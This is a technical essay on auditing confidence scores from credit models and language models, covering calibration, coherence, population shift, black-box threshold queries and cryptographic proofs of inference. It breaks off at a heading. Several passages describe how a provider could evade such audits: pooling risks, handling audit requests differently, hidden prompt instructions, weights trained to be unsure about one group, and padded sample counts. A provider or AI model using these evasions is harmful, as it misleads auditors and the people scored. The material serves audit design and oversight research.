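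Sandroni and Shmaya give the ideal version of this case. Outcomes are independent with a constant probability, the forecaster must announce the same number every time, and the test passes only a number equal to the long-run frequency. An ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate this test, although it requires infinite data. They also show that this protection fails if the constant probability is unknown. An honest forecaster may then revise its forecasts as it learns, so the test has to allow revisions. With any finite amount of data, an ignorant forecaster can use that freedom to manipulate the test.

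The danger is therefore greater in continuous monitoring, where a lender learns who repaid before it reports its next confidences. The lender can also manipulate the betting tests described earlier if it knows how the auditor will bet and can adjust its reports. An auditor can prevent this by having the lender commit to one model for the whole test.

Even so, a fixed model can pass the audit with very little information, because past repayment records are enough to estimate the average rate that the pooling lender reports.

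### Looking for withheld information

An auditor can make pooling harder by requiring multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups. Suppose the safer half of the applicants are those who have held the same job for more than two years. The pooling lender reports a 75% chance of repayment for them, but 95% repay, a gap of 20 percentage points. A characteristic that separates safer applicants less perfectly can also reveal a gap. If 70% of a subgroup come from the safer half, 83% of the subgroup repay, which is eight points more than the lender reports.

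To check calibration within groups of applicants, the auditor needs outcomes, enough cases and, above all, knowledge of the characteristic that defines the groups. If the lender tells applicants apart using years of account transactions that the auditor never sees, it can report their average risk instead of their individual risks without the audit detecting it. Multicalibration also gives the same result whether a lender ignored job history on purpose or never thought of using it.

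A proper scoring rule takes a different approach by giving the provider a reason to report what it knows. If the provider believes that an applicant will repay with probability p and reports r, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Reporting anything other than p raises the expected Brier score, but this matters only to a provider that loses something when its score rises. Suppose the lender values each extra refusal in the unwanted group at one euro. Pooling adds one refusal for every two applicants, worth 0.50 euros per applicant, and raises the expected Brier score by 0.04. To make pooling unprofitable, the regulator would have to charge more than 12.50 euros per applicant for each point on the Brier score. To set that charge, it would need to know what the refusals are worth to the lender.

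A fixed limit on the Brier score is a poor replacement. A limit of 0.19 would pass the pooling lender, while a limit of 0.15 would fail an honest lender whose applicants are hard to tell apart. Comparing groups has the same difficulty. Some researchers check whether scores rank people equally well in each racial group, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the true risks may be easier to rank in one group than in another.

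The most direct evidence that a score leaves information unused comes from a benchmark model that the auditor trains on similar data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a risk score from 1 to 10 for criminal defendants, with records of 3,377 people from Broward County in Florida. They measured how often a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. On defendants held back from training, COMPAS achieved 0.73 and their own fairly simple model, which didn't use race, achieved 0.75, so COMPAS had evidently left some information unused. They offer two innocent explanations for such a shortfall: COMPAS rounds its scores to ten levels, and its makers didn't train it specifically for that county.

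If a benchmark recovered the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 in the pooled example, about 120 labelled test cases from the group would be enough to detect its advantage over the lender four times out of five, by the usual normal approximation. Training such a benchmark would require many more cases, and they must include the features that separate the two halves.

The auditor can also use the benchmark to group applicants for a calibration check, for example by looking at what the lender reports for those to whom the benchmark gives 95%. This resembles the cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration conditional on what the others predicted. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), a true expert is guaranteed to pass this test whatever the other forecasters do. If an informed expert takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only in a topologically small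 set of situations.

None of these methods can show by itself that a provider knows more than it reports. A successful benchmark shows that better predictions were possible with the auditor's data, but not that the lender had made them. The lender may also hold better data than the auditor, so it could be withholding predictions even if the benchmark fails. Proof of withholding would have to come from inside the company, for example from a second score that the lender uses for pricing and that does separate the applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions. Even that may not be enough if the lender deliberately degraded the training data, because the model would not contain the better predictions. The auditor would then need records of how the lender prepared the data.

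### Calibrated but incoherent

A calibration audit also doesn't check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A language model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives two incompatible answers when asked the same question twice, it has assigned them a total probability of 120%.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests for such contradictions. Matta and colleagues call their tests CoherenceBench in the conference abstract. Their main experiment measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, in three ways. They asked the model to state a probability, read off the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and sampled 16 answers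 to count how many agreed.

One of the tests uses questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step when told who the director is, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step. With the sampling method, it was higher for 31.0% of the questions. Another test adds up the model's confidence in each of the different answers it gave to one question. With stated confidence, the sum differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, which means that many sums must have been far above 1.

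The experiment supports less than the paper claims. The abstract describes the methods as inconsistent "despite appearing well-calibrated", but none of them was well calibrated in the main experiment. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.251 for sampling and 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two methods. Also, with sixteen samples, the estimates of two close confidences will often come out in the wrong order by chance.

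Near-zero calibration errors do appear in a follow-up with smaller models. LLaMA-3.2-3B had an error of 0.000 for stated confidence, and its sums differed from 1 by 1.000 every time. These figures fit a model that gave every answer 0% and got every answer wrong. Such a model need not be contradicting itself, because the sums include only the answers it gave, and the right answer may be a different one. The simple example of the two 60% answers is therefore better support than these measurements for the general point that calibration does not guarantee coherence.

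The abstract also reports that common interventions improve calibration but leave the structural violations unchanged. One result in the paper goes against this. When Matta and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its violations of a related rule fell by 41%. Under that rule, confidence in a two-step answer should equal the product of the confidences in its steps.

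Coherence tests are still attractive to an auditor because they need no labels. If a model gives 70% to each of two incompatible answers, at most one can be right, so the model is overconfident by at least 20 percentage points on average over the pair. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict Wang's proof that nobody can estimate calibration error without labels. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) used such tests on a decision model called Jev. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation nearly added up to one, but Jev gave too much probability to statements that a case belongs to one particular category. Coherence tests can also find contradictions in single cases that cancel out in a calibration average.

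A coherence test needs a tolerance, just as a calibration audit does. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked pairs of statements against four inequalities that coherent probabilities must satisfy. No model satisfied all four exactly on more than 0.206% of the pairs in any subject area, so every model would fail a test that required exact coherence.

The pooling lender would pass even if the audit's tolerance were zero. It reports 75% for "repays" and 25% for "defaults" for every applicant in the group.

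### When the population changes

Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is applied to. If the lender's model keeps predicting a 75% chance of repayment, which was correct in good years, after a recession reduces the repayment rate to 50%, its calibration error becomes 0.25 although its parameters have not changed. An earlier audit, even if entirely correct, would be little evidence of the model's calibration for new applicants.

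*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example with five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Besides probabilities, the study uses prediction sets, which contain one or more possible diagnoses, or occasionally none. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to choose a cut-off for including a diagnosis, so that the set contains the true one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds on average across patients, and it assumes that new patients come from the same population as the labelled ones.

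Eniolade developed the models with data on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On 61 patients held back for testing, the prediction sets from four of the models contained the true diagnosis more than 90% of the time, and the fifth model's sets contained it 80.3% of the time. When Eniolade applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage fell to between 20.6% and 24.7%. The expected calibration error was at most 0.022 on the Indian test patients, with recalibration applied where it helped, but rose to between 0.680 and 0.761 on the Boston patients.

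The second cohort was small and very different. Only 23 of its 97 patients (23.7%) had the disease, and the data came from a public demonstration set meant for testing software. Seven of the 24 features the models use were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The models could no longer rank patients much better than chance. One of them, a logistic regression, always gave a single diagnosis and had a coverage of 23.7%, the same as if it had declared every patient ill.

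Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation, and the numbers do not predict how much a model would deteriorate between two ordinary hospitals. But they show that a formal 90% guarantee can fail completely when its assumption about the population is false. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the audit on recent cases from where the provider uses the model.

### Why a failed audit does not prove deceit

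The same facts limit what an auditor can conclude from a failed audit. A model may fail because its population changed, because its developers overfitted it, or because the auditor chose poor labels.

A failed audit is weaker evidence of deceit when these innocent causes are common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers manipulate the confidence their models report, and the audit catches 45 of them. If a fifth of the 950 honest providers also fail because their models are badly calibrated, that adds 190 innocent failures, and only about 19% of the 235 failures involve manipulation.

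The pattern of errors can strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Guo and colleagues found that large networks tend to be overconfident, so severe underconfidence for one group that the lender would rather avoid needs an explanation. That explanation might still be innocent, such as very few training examples from the group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say they know of no evidence that organisations have deliberately left relevant information out of risk scores. They add that negligence can have similar effects.

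To establish whether a provider meant to mislead, an auditor would have to examine how it trained the model. Rabanser and colleagues say that a cryptographic proof of training could in principle show that nobody chose the parameters to mislead, but they consider existing methods feasible only for simple models. Without such a proof, the evidence has to come from documents, training data and witnesses.

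Whether a regulator needs to prove intent depends on the law. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), the US Constitution bars government agents from purposeful discrimination, while some employment and housing statutes also forbid practices with unjustified adverse effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The company's motive did not affect the ruling. Under such a standard, a regulator could act on a lender's unjustified refusals without first deciding whether the lender intended them.

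## Auditing the confidence of language models

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigned to the words it wrote, a percentage it states when asked, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These measures often differ, so an auditor must choose one before testing calibration.

### Three signals and how to turn them into numbers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the auditor can compare only the scores of the answer tokens. With scores of 3.1 for "A" and 1.7 for "B", the model's confidence in A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%.

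A model's confidence is harder to measure when it answers in free text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead. That average can rank answers from more to less likely to be right, but it isn't a probability of being right, so auditors need to convert it into one using labelled cases before they can check its calibration.

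Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ask the model for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by 10. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mostly let the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain" and use the midpoint of the phrase's range. The auditor also needs a rule for unusable replies. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, asked four models for a percentage and left replies with no readable number out of the calibration error. For two of the models, these were about 5 to 7% of replies. An audit should report how many cases it drops, because a model that tends to omit the number on hard questions would look better calibrated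 than it is.

To measure agreement, the auditor asks the same question several times with random sampling on and counts how often each answer appears. Too few samples distort the result badly. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% on each of many questions, and "yes" is right for 80% of them, so its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated. An auditor who draws one sample per question always sees 100% agreement, but the sampled answers are right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the model looks severely overconfident.

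When answers are free text, the auditor also has to decide which samples agree. Semantic entropy uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning, then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. Zhang and colleagues drew five samples per question to measure this. Entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 1, so they could check whether it rises when stated confidence falls, but not whether it is calibrated.

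### What commercial interfaces reveal

Kumaran and colleagues write that most deployed models do not expose the first signal, token probabilities, and Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, say the same of the leading chat interfaces on which companies build agents. Some interfaces offer an indirect route to them. Plaud and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation, consulted in August 2026, for the logit_bias setting, which lets a customer add a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's raw score. The customer doesn't see the score but can see whether the change alters the answer.

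Stated confidence and repeated sampling require only ordinary requests to the model. Anyone can ask it for its confidence as a percentage or ask it the same question ten times, although asking ten times costs ten times as much.

### How far the signals agree

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on eight tasks with fixed answers. When they averaged each signal over all the questions in a given combination of task, model and prompt, the averages were moderately correlated (0.48). Across the individual questions within a combination, the average correlation was only 0.135. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the question-level relationship, which is nearly absent.

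Part of the reason is that models trained to follow instructions tend to give nearly all their answers a token probability close to 1 and a stated score close to the top of the scale. This lack of variation makes a correlation hard to detect. Their stated scores were also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base versions. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the stated scores but did not bring them closer to the token probabilities.

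A low correlation doesn't show which signal is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat token probabilities as the truth. It could also mean that the two signals measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, looked for the source of the stated confidence inside Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the line break directly after the answer can't depend on the later request.

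Even so, when Kumaran and colleagues copied the internal activity at that line break from a high-confidence case into a low-confidence one, the stated confidence rose, and the reverse swap lowered it. Copying between two cases with similar confidence had much less effect. When they blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote the rating, the rating hardly changed. The model apparently forms an assessment as it finishes answering and retrieves it when asked. The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering.

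This assessment is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call the assessment a richer evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence was no better than the average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability and 0.5 for guessing. A passed audit of one signal is therefore poor evidence about the other.

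### The prompt is part of the measurement

Comparisons between confidence signals also depend on how the auditor puts the question. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability for five open models on four question-answering datasets. For each of the 20 combinations, they kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed and changed only the text that precedes the answer when they read its token probability. On average, the two signals differed by 0.304 in ECE, and changing the text shifted that difference by 0.287. In eight combinations, the better-calibrated signal became the worse one. Comparing AUROC instead also produced eight reversals. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction.

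Plaud and colleagues found a similar effect from an even smaller change. They asked models whether a statement was true, with "A" for true and "B" for false, then swapped the letters. The swap changed the probability that Mistral 7B gave to the same verdict by an average of 23.2 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.7. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the average change was about 5 points. An audit result therefore applies only to the exact prompt tested. The auditor should use the same prompt that is used for real requests and, as with the bins, choose it before seeing any outcomes.

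People can also change the wording on purpose. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, report that altered inputs lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. For Llama 3 8B, one kind of alteration reduced the average from 87.1% to 83.1% on one set of questions but from 43.2% to 23.2% on another. The altered inputs often changed the answer as well, so some of the lower figures are for different answers. Most of the defences they tried failed or made matters worse. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

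### Estimating calibration from yes-or-no answers

If the interface hides token probabilities but accepts changes to the raw scores, an auditor can still estimate calibration error with one request per test case. Plaud and colleagues do this for true-or-false questions. The hidden score S is the probability the model gives to "true", so S = 0.1 means 90% confidence in "false".

The auditor picks a threshold t and subtracts ln(t/(1 − t)) from the raw score of "true". For t = 0.8, this is about 1.39. The model would normally answer "true" whenever S is at least 0.5. After the subtraction, it answers "true" only if S is at least 0.8, so the reply shows whether the hidden score reaches 0.8. The auditor also adds 50 to the raw scores of both answers so that the model doesn't write anything else. In 4,000 trial requests to four open models, the reply matched the real score every time.

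With four or five such requests about the same question, the auditor could home in on its score, much as one finds a number by repeatedly halving a range. Plaud and colleagues avoid that expense by asking about each question only once. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins with edges t₀, t₁, …, t_M, split the questions at random into M groups, and test each group at a different edge. A score lies in a bin if it is above the lower edge and not above the upper one, so the auditor can learn about the bin by subtracting the results of two neighbouring groups:

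Δₘ = average over group m−1 of (Y − aₘ) × Q(tₘ₋₁) − average over group m of (Y − aₘ) × Q(tₘ)

Here Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, aₘ is the midpoint of bin m, and Q(t) is 1 if the model answered "true" at threshold t and 0 if not. No request is needed at the outer edges, 0 and 1, because the reply there is known in advance. The estimated calibration error is the sum of |Δₘ| over all bins.

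Suppose each group has 1,000 statements. At a threshold of 0.6, the model answers "true" to 800, of which 620 are true. At 0.8, for a different 1,000 statements, it answers "true" to 600, of which 480 are true. So about 200 statements in every 1,000 have scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and 140 of those, or 70%, are true. This matches the bin's midpoint, so Δ is zero. In the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, 80% of the 600 statements are true but the midpoint is 0.9, so the bin adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the estimate. The auditor can calculate these figures without learning which bin any particular statement belongs to.

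Saving requests increases the error in the audit's estimate. Using the midpoint of a bin creates a false gap between confidence and accuracy if the scores sit near one edge. Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer statements for each threshold. Plaud and colleagues prove that, if accuracy changes smoothly with the score, the bin width that best balances these errors under their bound makes the typical error shrink at least as fast as N^(−1/5), where N is the number of statements. The corresponding bound for an auditor who sees the scores is N^(−1/3). If the errors actually shrink at these rates, as they did in simulations with a calibrated model, halving the error takes 32 times as many statements when the scores are hidden and eight times as many when they are visible.

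They tested the method on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, and on MMLU, whose four-choice exam questions they turned into 56,168 true-or-false ones. The table shows how far different estimates were from the ECE computed with full access to the scores.

| Model and questions | ECE with full access | Error of one threshold request | Error using stated confidence | Error using one sample | Error using eight samples |
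|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 |
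| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Among the methods that use one request per question, the threshold method was the most accurate in six of the eight rows. Both exceptions involve Qwen, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a single sample already estimates them fairly well. The two errors of 0.001 are probably partly luck, because chance alone should move the estimate by around 0.005 if the auditor splits the MMLU questions among about nine thresholds, as the theory suggests. The stated confidence column measures how well stated confidence substitutes for the hidden scores, not how well calibrated it is.

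The Brier score is even easier to estimate, because it doesn't need bins. The auditor draws a random threshold T between 0 and 1 for each statement. The penalty is 2(1 − T) if the statement is true and the reply is "false", and 2T if the statement is false and the reply is "true". Correct replies receive no penalty. For a true statement with a hidden score of 0.7, the auditor records a penalty only when T is above 0.7, and the average penalty over all thresholds is 0.09, the squared error (1 − 0.7)². In all eight rows, the estimate had a root-mean-square error of at most 0.007 relative to the real Brier score. An auditor can therefore learn something about informativeness as well as calibration from a service that never shows a probability.

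These results come from open models that stood in for a commercial service, and after the 4,000 trial requests Plaud and colleagues simulated the replies from known scores. The method handles only questions with two answers. It measures the provider's own model using probabilities that the provider may never show anyone, so it does not test the percentages the model states to users. The method also depends on the provider to apply the adjustment honestly. Requests with large adjustments to two answer tokens are easy to recognise, so a provider that wanted to deceive the auditor could handle them differently from ordinary requests.

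### Scoring an agent with a second model

An auditor who can't get a usable signal from a provider's model can use a different model. Zhao and colleagues at Amazon do this for agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as issuing a refund, querying a database or running code. The auditor gives a smaller open model the agent's instructions and proposed action, then uses its token probabilities to judge the action.

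They derive several scores from it. One is the probability that the second model gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another is the probability it gives to the values the agent filled in, such as the order number in a refund. Some values are likely whatever the customer wrote, so a variant takes the value's log-probability and subtracts the log-probability it gets when the request is hidden. If the second model gives the currency "USD" a probability of 95% with the request and 94% without it, the match is almost no evidence that the agent read the request properly. An order number whose probability rises from 0.1% to 90% when the request is shown is strong evidence.

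Zhao and colleagues used AUROC to compare these scores with the stated confidence of five agents they don't name. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the "yes" score reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, they used a large open model for this test instead of one of the small ones they recommend. With a small model and 2,439 actions from five datasets, the advantage of the "yes" score was only 0.022 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). On a collection of function calls, the scores based on filled-in values beat the stated confidence of three other agents by 0.07 to 0.28.

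The second model does not have to be more capable than the agent for this to work, because the method of measuring its confidence also matters. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B, an open model, and found that using its probability for "yes" instead of asking it for a number from 0 to 100 raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

Agreement among samples is a weak measure of confidence when an agent rarely varies its actions. Two of the agents proposed the same action in 94 to 96% of repeated attempts, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model's scores. For agents that varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model had no clear advantage. The second model failed on a benchmark where most errors came from omitting a necessary action, because there was no action to score.

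When Zhao and colleagues let an agent carry out only the highest-scoring half of its actions and sent the rest to a person, the accuracy of the accepted actions rose by 5 to 30 percentage points. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A second model could rank every action correctly by its chance of success and still report 99% for actions that succeed 70% of the time, so an auditor who wants calibrated probabilities still has to fit and test them on labelled cases.

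This method also replaces the provider's report instead of testing it. An operator who uses a second model no longer has to rely on the confidence that the provider's model states, but the second model's scores alone don't show whether that stated confidence is honest or calibrated.

### Testing a correction before adopting it

An auditor or customer who finds that a provider's numbers are too high may want to keep them and correct them, for example by reading every 90% as 80%. Before relying on the correction, they should test whether it makes the numbers better. Dey and colleagues do this with a betting scheme like the one for continuous monitoring, except that the bet compares two scores. For each labelled prompt, the auditor computes D, the squared error of the corrected score minus that of the original. The money is then multiplied by

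1 − s × D / B,

where s is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and B is the largest value D could take in either direction. If the correction changes no score by more than δ, B is δ(2 − δ).

With scores of 90% and 80%, δ is 0.1 and B is 0.19. A right answer favours the original score, and D is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. A wrong answer favours the correction, and D is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. If the auditor bets with s = 0.5, each right answer multiplies the money by about 0.92 and each wrong one by about 1.45. The bet is fair if the model is right 85% of the time, halfway between the two scores. At higher accuracy, the auditor should expect to lose money. So if the correction doesn't help, the chance of ending with 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%.

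If the model is right 80% of the time, it typically takes about 370 labelled prompts for the money to grow twentyfold. That is a lot of labelling for a ten-point correction, but the correction only lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Nobody knows the best value of s in advance, so Dey and colleagues split the money among five values, which somewhat increases the number of prompts needed. With several candidate corrections, the growth target rises in proportion, to 40 times the starting money for two and 60 times for three. Dey and colleagues assume that the prompts are independent and that nobody used them to design the correction.

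The test compares the provider's original scores with the corrected ones, so it also measures the provider's own report. If the corrected scores do better, they replace the originals. But because the correction keeps the scores in the same order, it can't add information, and a company that sends the least certain tenth of cases to a person will review almost exactly the same ones as before. Consistent with this, Dey and colleagues found that a lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about what to review.

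### When the provider reports the samples

Some providers draw the repeated samples themselves and report them along with the most common answer. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show that a provider that charges for each sample can report more samples than it needed while appearing to follow its published stopping rule. The provider can still pass a likelihood-ratio audit, which compares how probable the reported list is under honest and dishonest behaviour. In their simulations, most lists contained few extra samples, but a small share contained hundreds or thousands.

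Qiu and colleagues study overcharging, not confidence. But if the provider controls which list of samples the user sees, and the best audit of a single list can miss manipulation, we can infer that a level of agreement computed from that list is only as trustworthy as the provider. Qiu and colleagues expect repeated cheating to be harder to hide from an auditor who combines evidence from many requests. An auditor can also avoid relying on the provider's list by sending the same question several times as separate requests.

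### Who decides which answers are right

All of these methods except the scoring itself need labels, so the studies above chose tasks where labels are easy to get. Plaud and colleagues turned exam questions into true-or-false statements. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration only on tasks with fixed answers, because correctness is less clear-cut in free text. Zhao and colleagues used only benchmarks where a program could check the result, for example by running the code. Many of the things people ask a chatbot to do, such as summarise a contract or explain a diagnosis, have no such check.

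The usual substitute is a second language model that grades the answers, and its mistakes affect the measured calibration error. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and the grader misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The grader will then mark 86% of the answers as right (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), and a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident by four percentage points.

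People can correct this by grading a random sample of the same answers. Dey and colleagues use prediction-powered inference for a similar purpose. The auditor takes the grader's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades in the sample. With 10,000 automatic grades and 500 human ones, the corrected accuracy in this example would be 90%, give or take about 2.0 percentage points. The 500 human grades alone would give a margin of about 2.6 points, so the automatic grades help but are far from a substitute for human grades.

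Human graders also need a definition of "right". An answer with nine true claims and one false one gets a label of 0 if any false claim makes the whole answer wrong, but 0.9 if the label is the share of true claims. A model that reports 90% confidence in many such answers is severely overconfident under the first rule and perfectly calibrated under the second, so the auditor has to agree with the provider on what the confidence figure refers to before grading starts.

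## Proving cryptographically that the claimed model computed the number

A calibration audit tests the numbers a provider sends, whatever produced them. A cryptographic proof that the provider attaches to its answer is the strongest evidence that a particular number came from the advertised model.

### The statement a proof covers

Suppose the lender has published a commitment C to its model's weights, the parameters set by training. For an applicant with data x, it returns a prediction and a confidence, together called y. A proof of inference then establishes the following statement:

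There are weights W such that C is a commitment to W, and F(W, x) = y.

F is the public procedure for running the model, including its layers, operations and rounding rules. The auditor knows C, x and y. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about W.

The proof covers only what appears in the statement. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models. Its statement contains the prompt, the reply, the commitment, the rules for choosing tokens and stopping, and a random number supplied by the client. If the model wrote "I'm 85% sure", the 85% is part of the reply, so the proof covers it. The statement doesn't include the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, so a provider that listed them next to the reply could list any numbers.

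The recipe F needs as much protection as the weights. In the lender's example, dividing the raw scores by 8 lowered the confidence from 88% to 56%. If the proven statement didn't fix the divisor, the lender could choose a new one for each applicant and prove every result. Solberg therefore has the auditor get a digest of all the constants from a public registry, never from the server. The input needs protection too, because a provider can put hidden instructions before a user's question. An instruction to sound unsure about one district would change the stated confidence even though the model ran correctly. Sable therefore requires that the client see the whole input, including any hidden instructions.

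The statement does not cover how the provider chose W. A lender that used Mirage to make its model unsure about one group can commit to the resulting weights and prove that they produced every 55% it reports. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), another proof system, explicitly leaves the verification of training out of scope. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) adds that a commitment binds the provider to a set of weights, not to a product name. Anyone can recompute the commitment from public weights and compare it with C. If the weights are secret, the auditor has to test the model behind C, for example by requiring a proof with every answer in the calibration audit.

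### Turning the network into arithmetic

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with measurements, describes three building blocks that most of these proofs share: commitments, a protocol called sumcheck, and lookup tables.

The commitment has to let the provider reveal selected values without handing over the whole file, which a Merkle tree makes possible. The provider cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. To reveal one piece out of a million, it sends that piece and about 20 hashes, which a verifier uses to recompute the published hash. Before building the tree, Sable encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing a single weight changes more than half of the encoded values. The verifier can then detect a change with a few random checks.

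All calculations use a finite field, meaning whole numbers that start again from zero when they reach a prime p, like hours on a clock. Sable's p is 2,130,706,433. Because p + 3 and 3 are equal in this arithmetic, a provider could exploit any sum that grew past p. Solberg rules this out by bounding every intermediate value. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about a quarter of p.

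### Checking a matrix product by sumcheck

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of weights times inputs. For example, a neuron with weights 1, 2, 3, 5 and inputs 2, 1, 4, 3 outputs 2 + 2 + 12 + 15 = 31. An auditor who recalculated these sums for a whole network would need the weights and would be repeating the provider's work. Sumcheck instead halves the number of terms in the sum in each round.

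In the first round, the provider draws a straight line from each value in the first half of a list to its partner in the second half. The weights 1 and 3 become 1 + 2r, and 2 and 5 become 2 + 3r. The inputs become 2 + 2r and 1 + 2r. Setting r = 0 gives back the first half and r = 1 the second. The provider multiplies the lines, adds them up and sends the result:

g(r) = (1 + 2r)(2 + 2r) + (2 + 3r)(1 + 2r) = 4 + 13r + 10r².

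The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 27 = 31 and then picks a random r, say 6. The lists now have two entries each, weights 13 and 20 and inputs 14 and 13, and the provider must show that 13 × 14 + 20 × 13 equals g(6), which is 442. A second round with r = 3 leaves a single weight, 34, and a single input, 11, whose product must be 374. The auditor can work out the 11 from the inputs and gets the 34 from the commitment, along with evidence that the committed weights, combined with the auditor's random numbers, give 34.

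If the provider claims 32 instead of 31, it has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so unless the auditor happens to pick one of those points, the provider starts the next round with another false claim. With n rounds and polynomials of degree d, a false sum passes with probability at most nd/|F|, where F is now the field, not the recipe, and |F| is the number of values the auditor picks from. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ values. A sum over 5,120 inputs takes 13 rounds, so the bound is about one in 10³⁶.

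To check a whole matrix, the auditor uses random multipliers to combine all its entries into one claim. A claim about the inputs of the last layer is also a claim about the outputs of the layer before it, so the check works backwards through the network to the prompt. In practice, no auditor needs to be present, because the provider replaces each of the auditor's random numbers with one derived from a hash of everything it has sent so far. This method, known as Fiat–Shamir, turns the proof into a file that others can check later.

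### Checking softmax with a table

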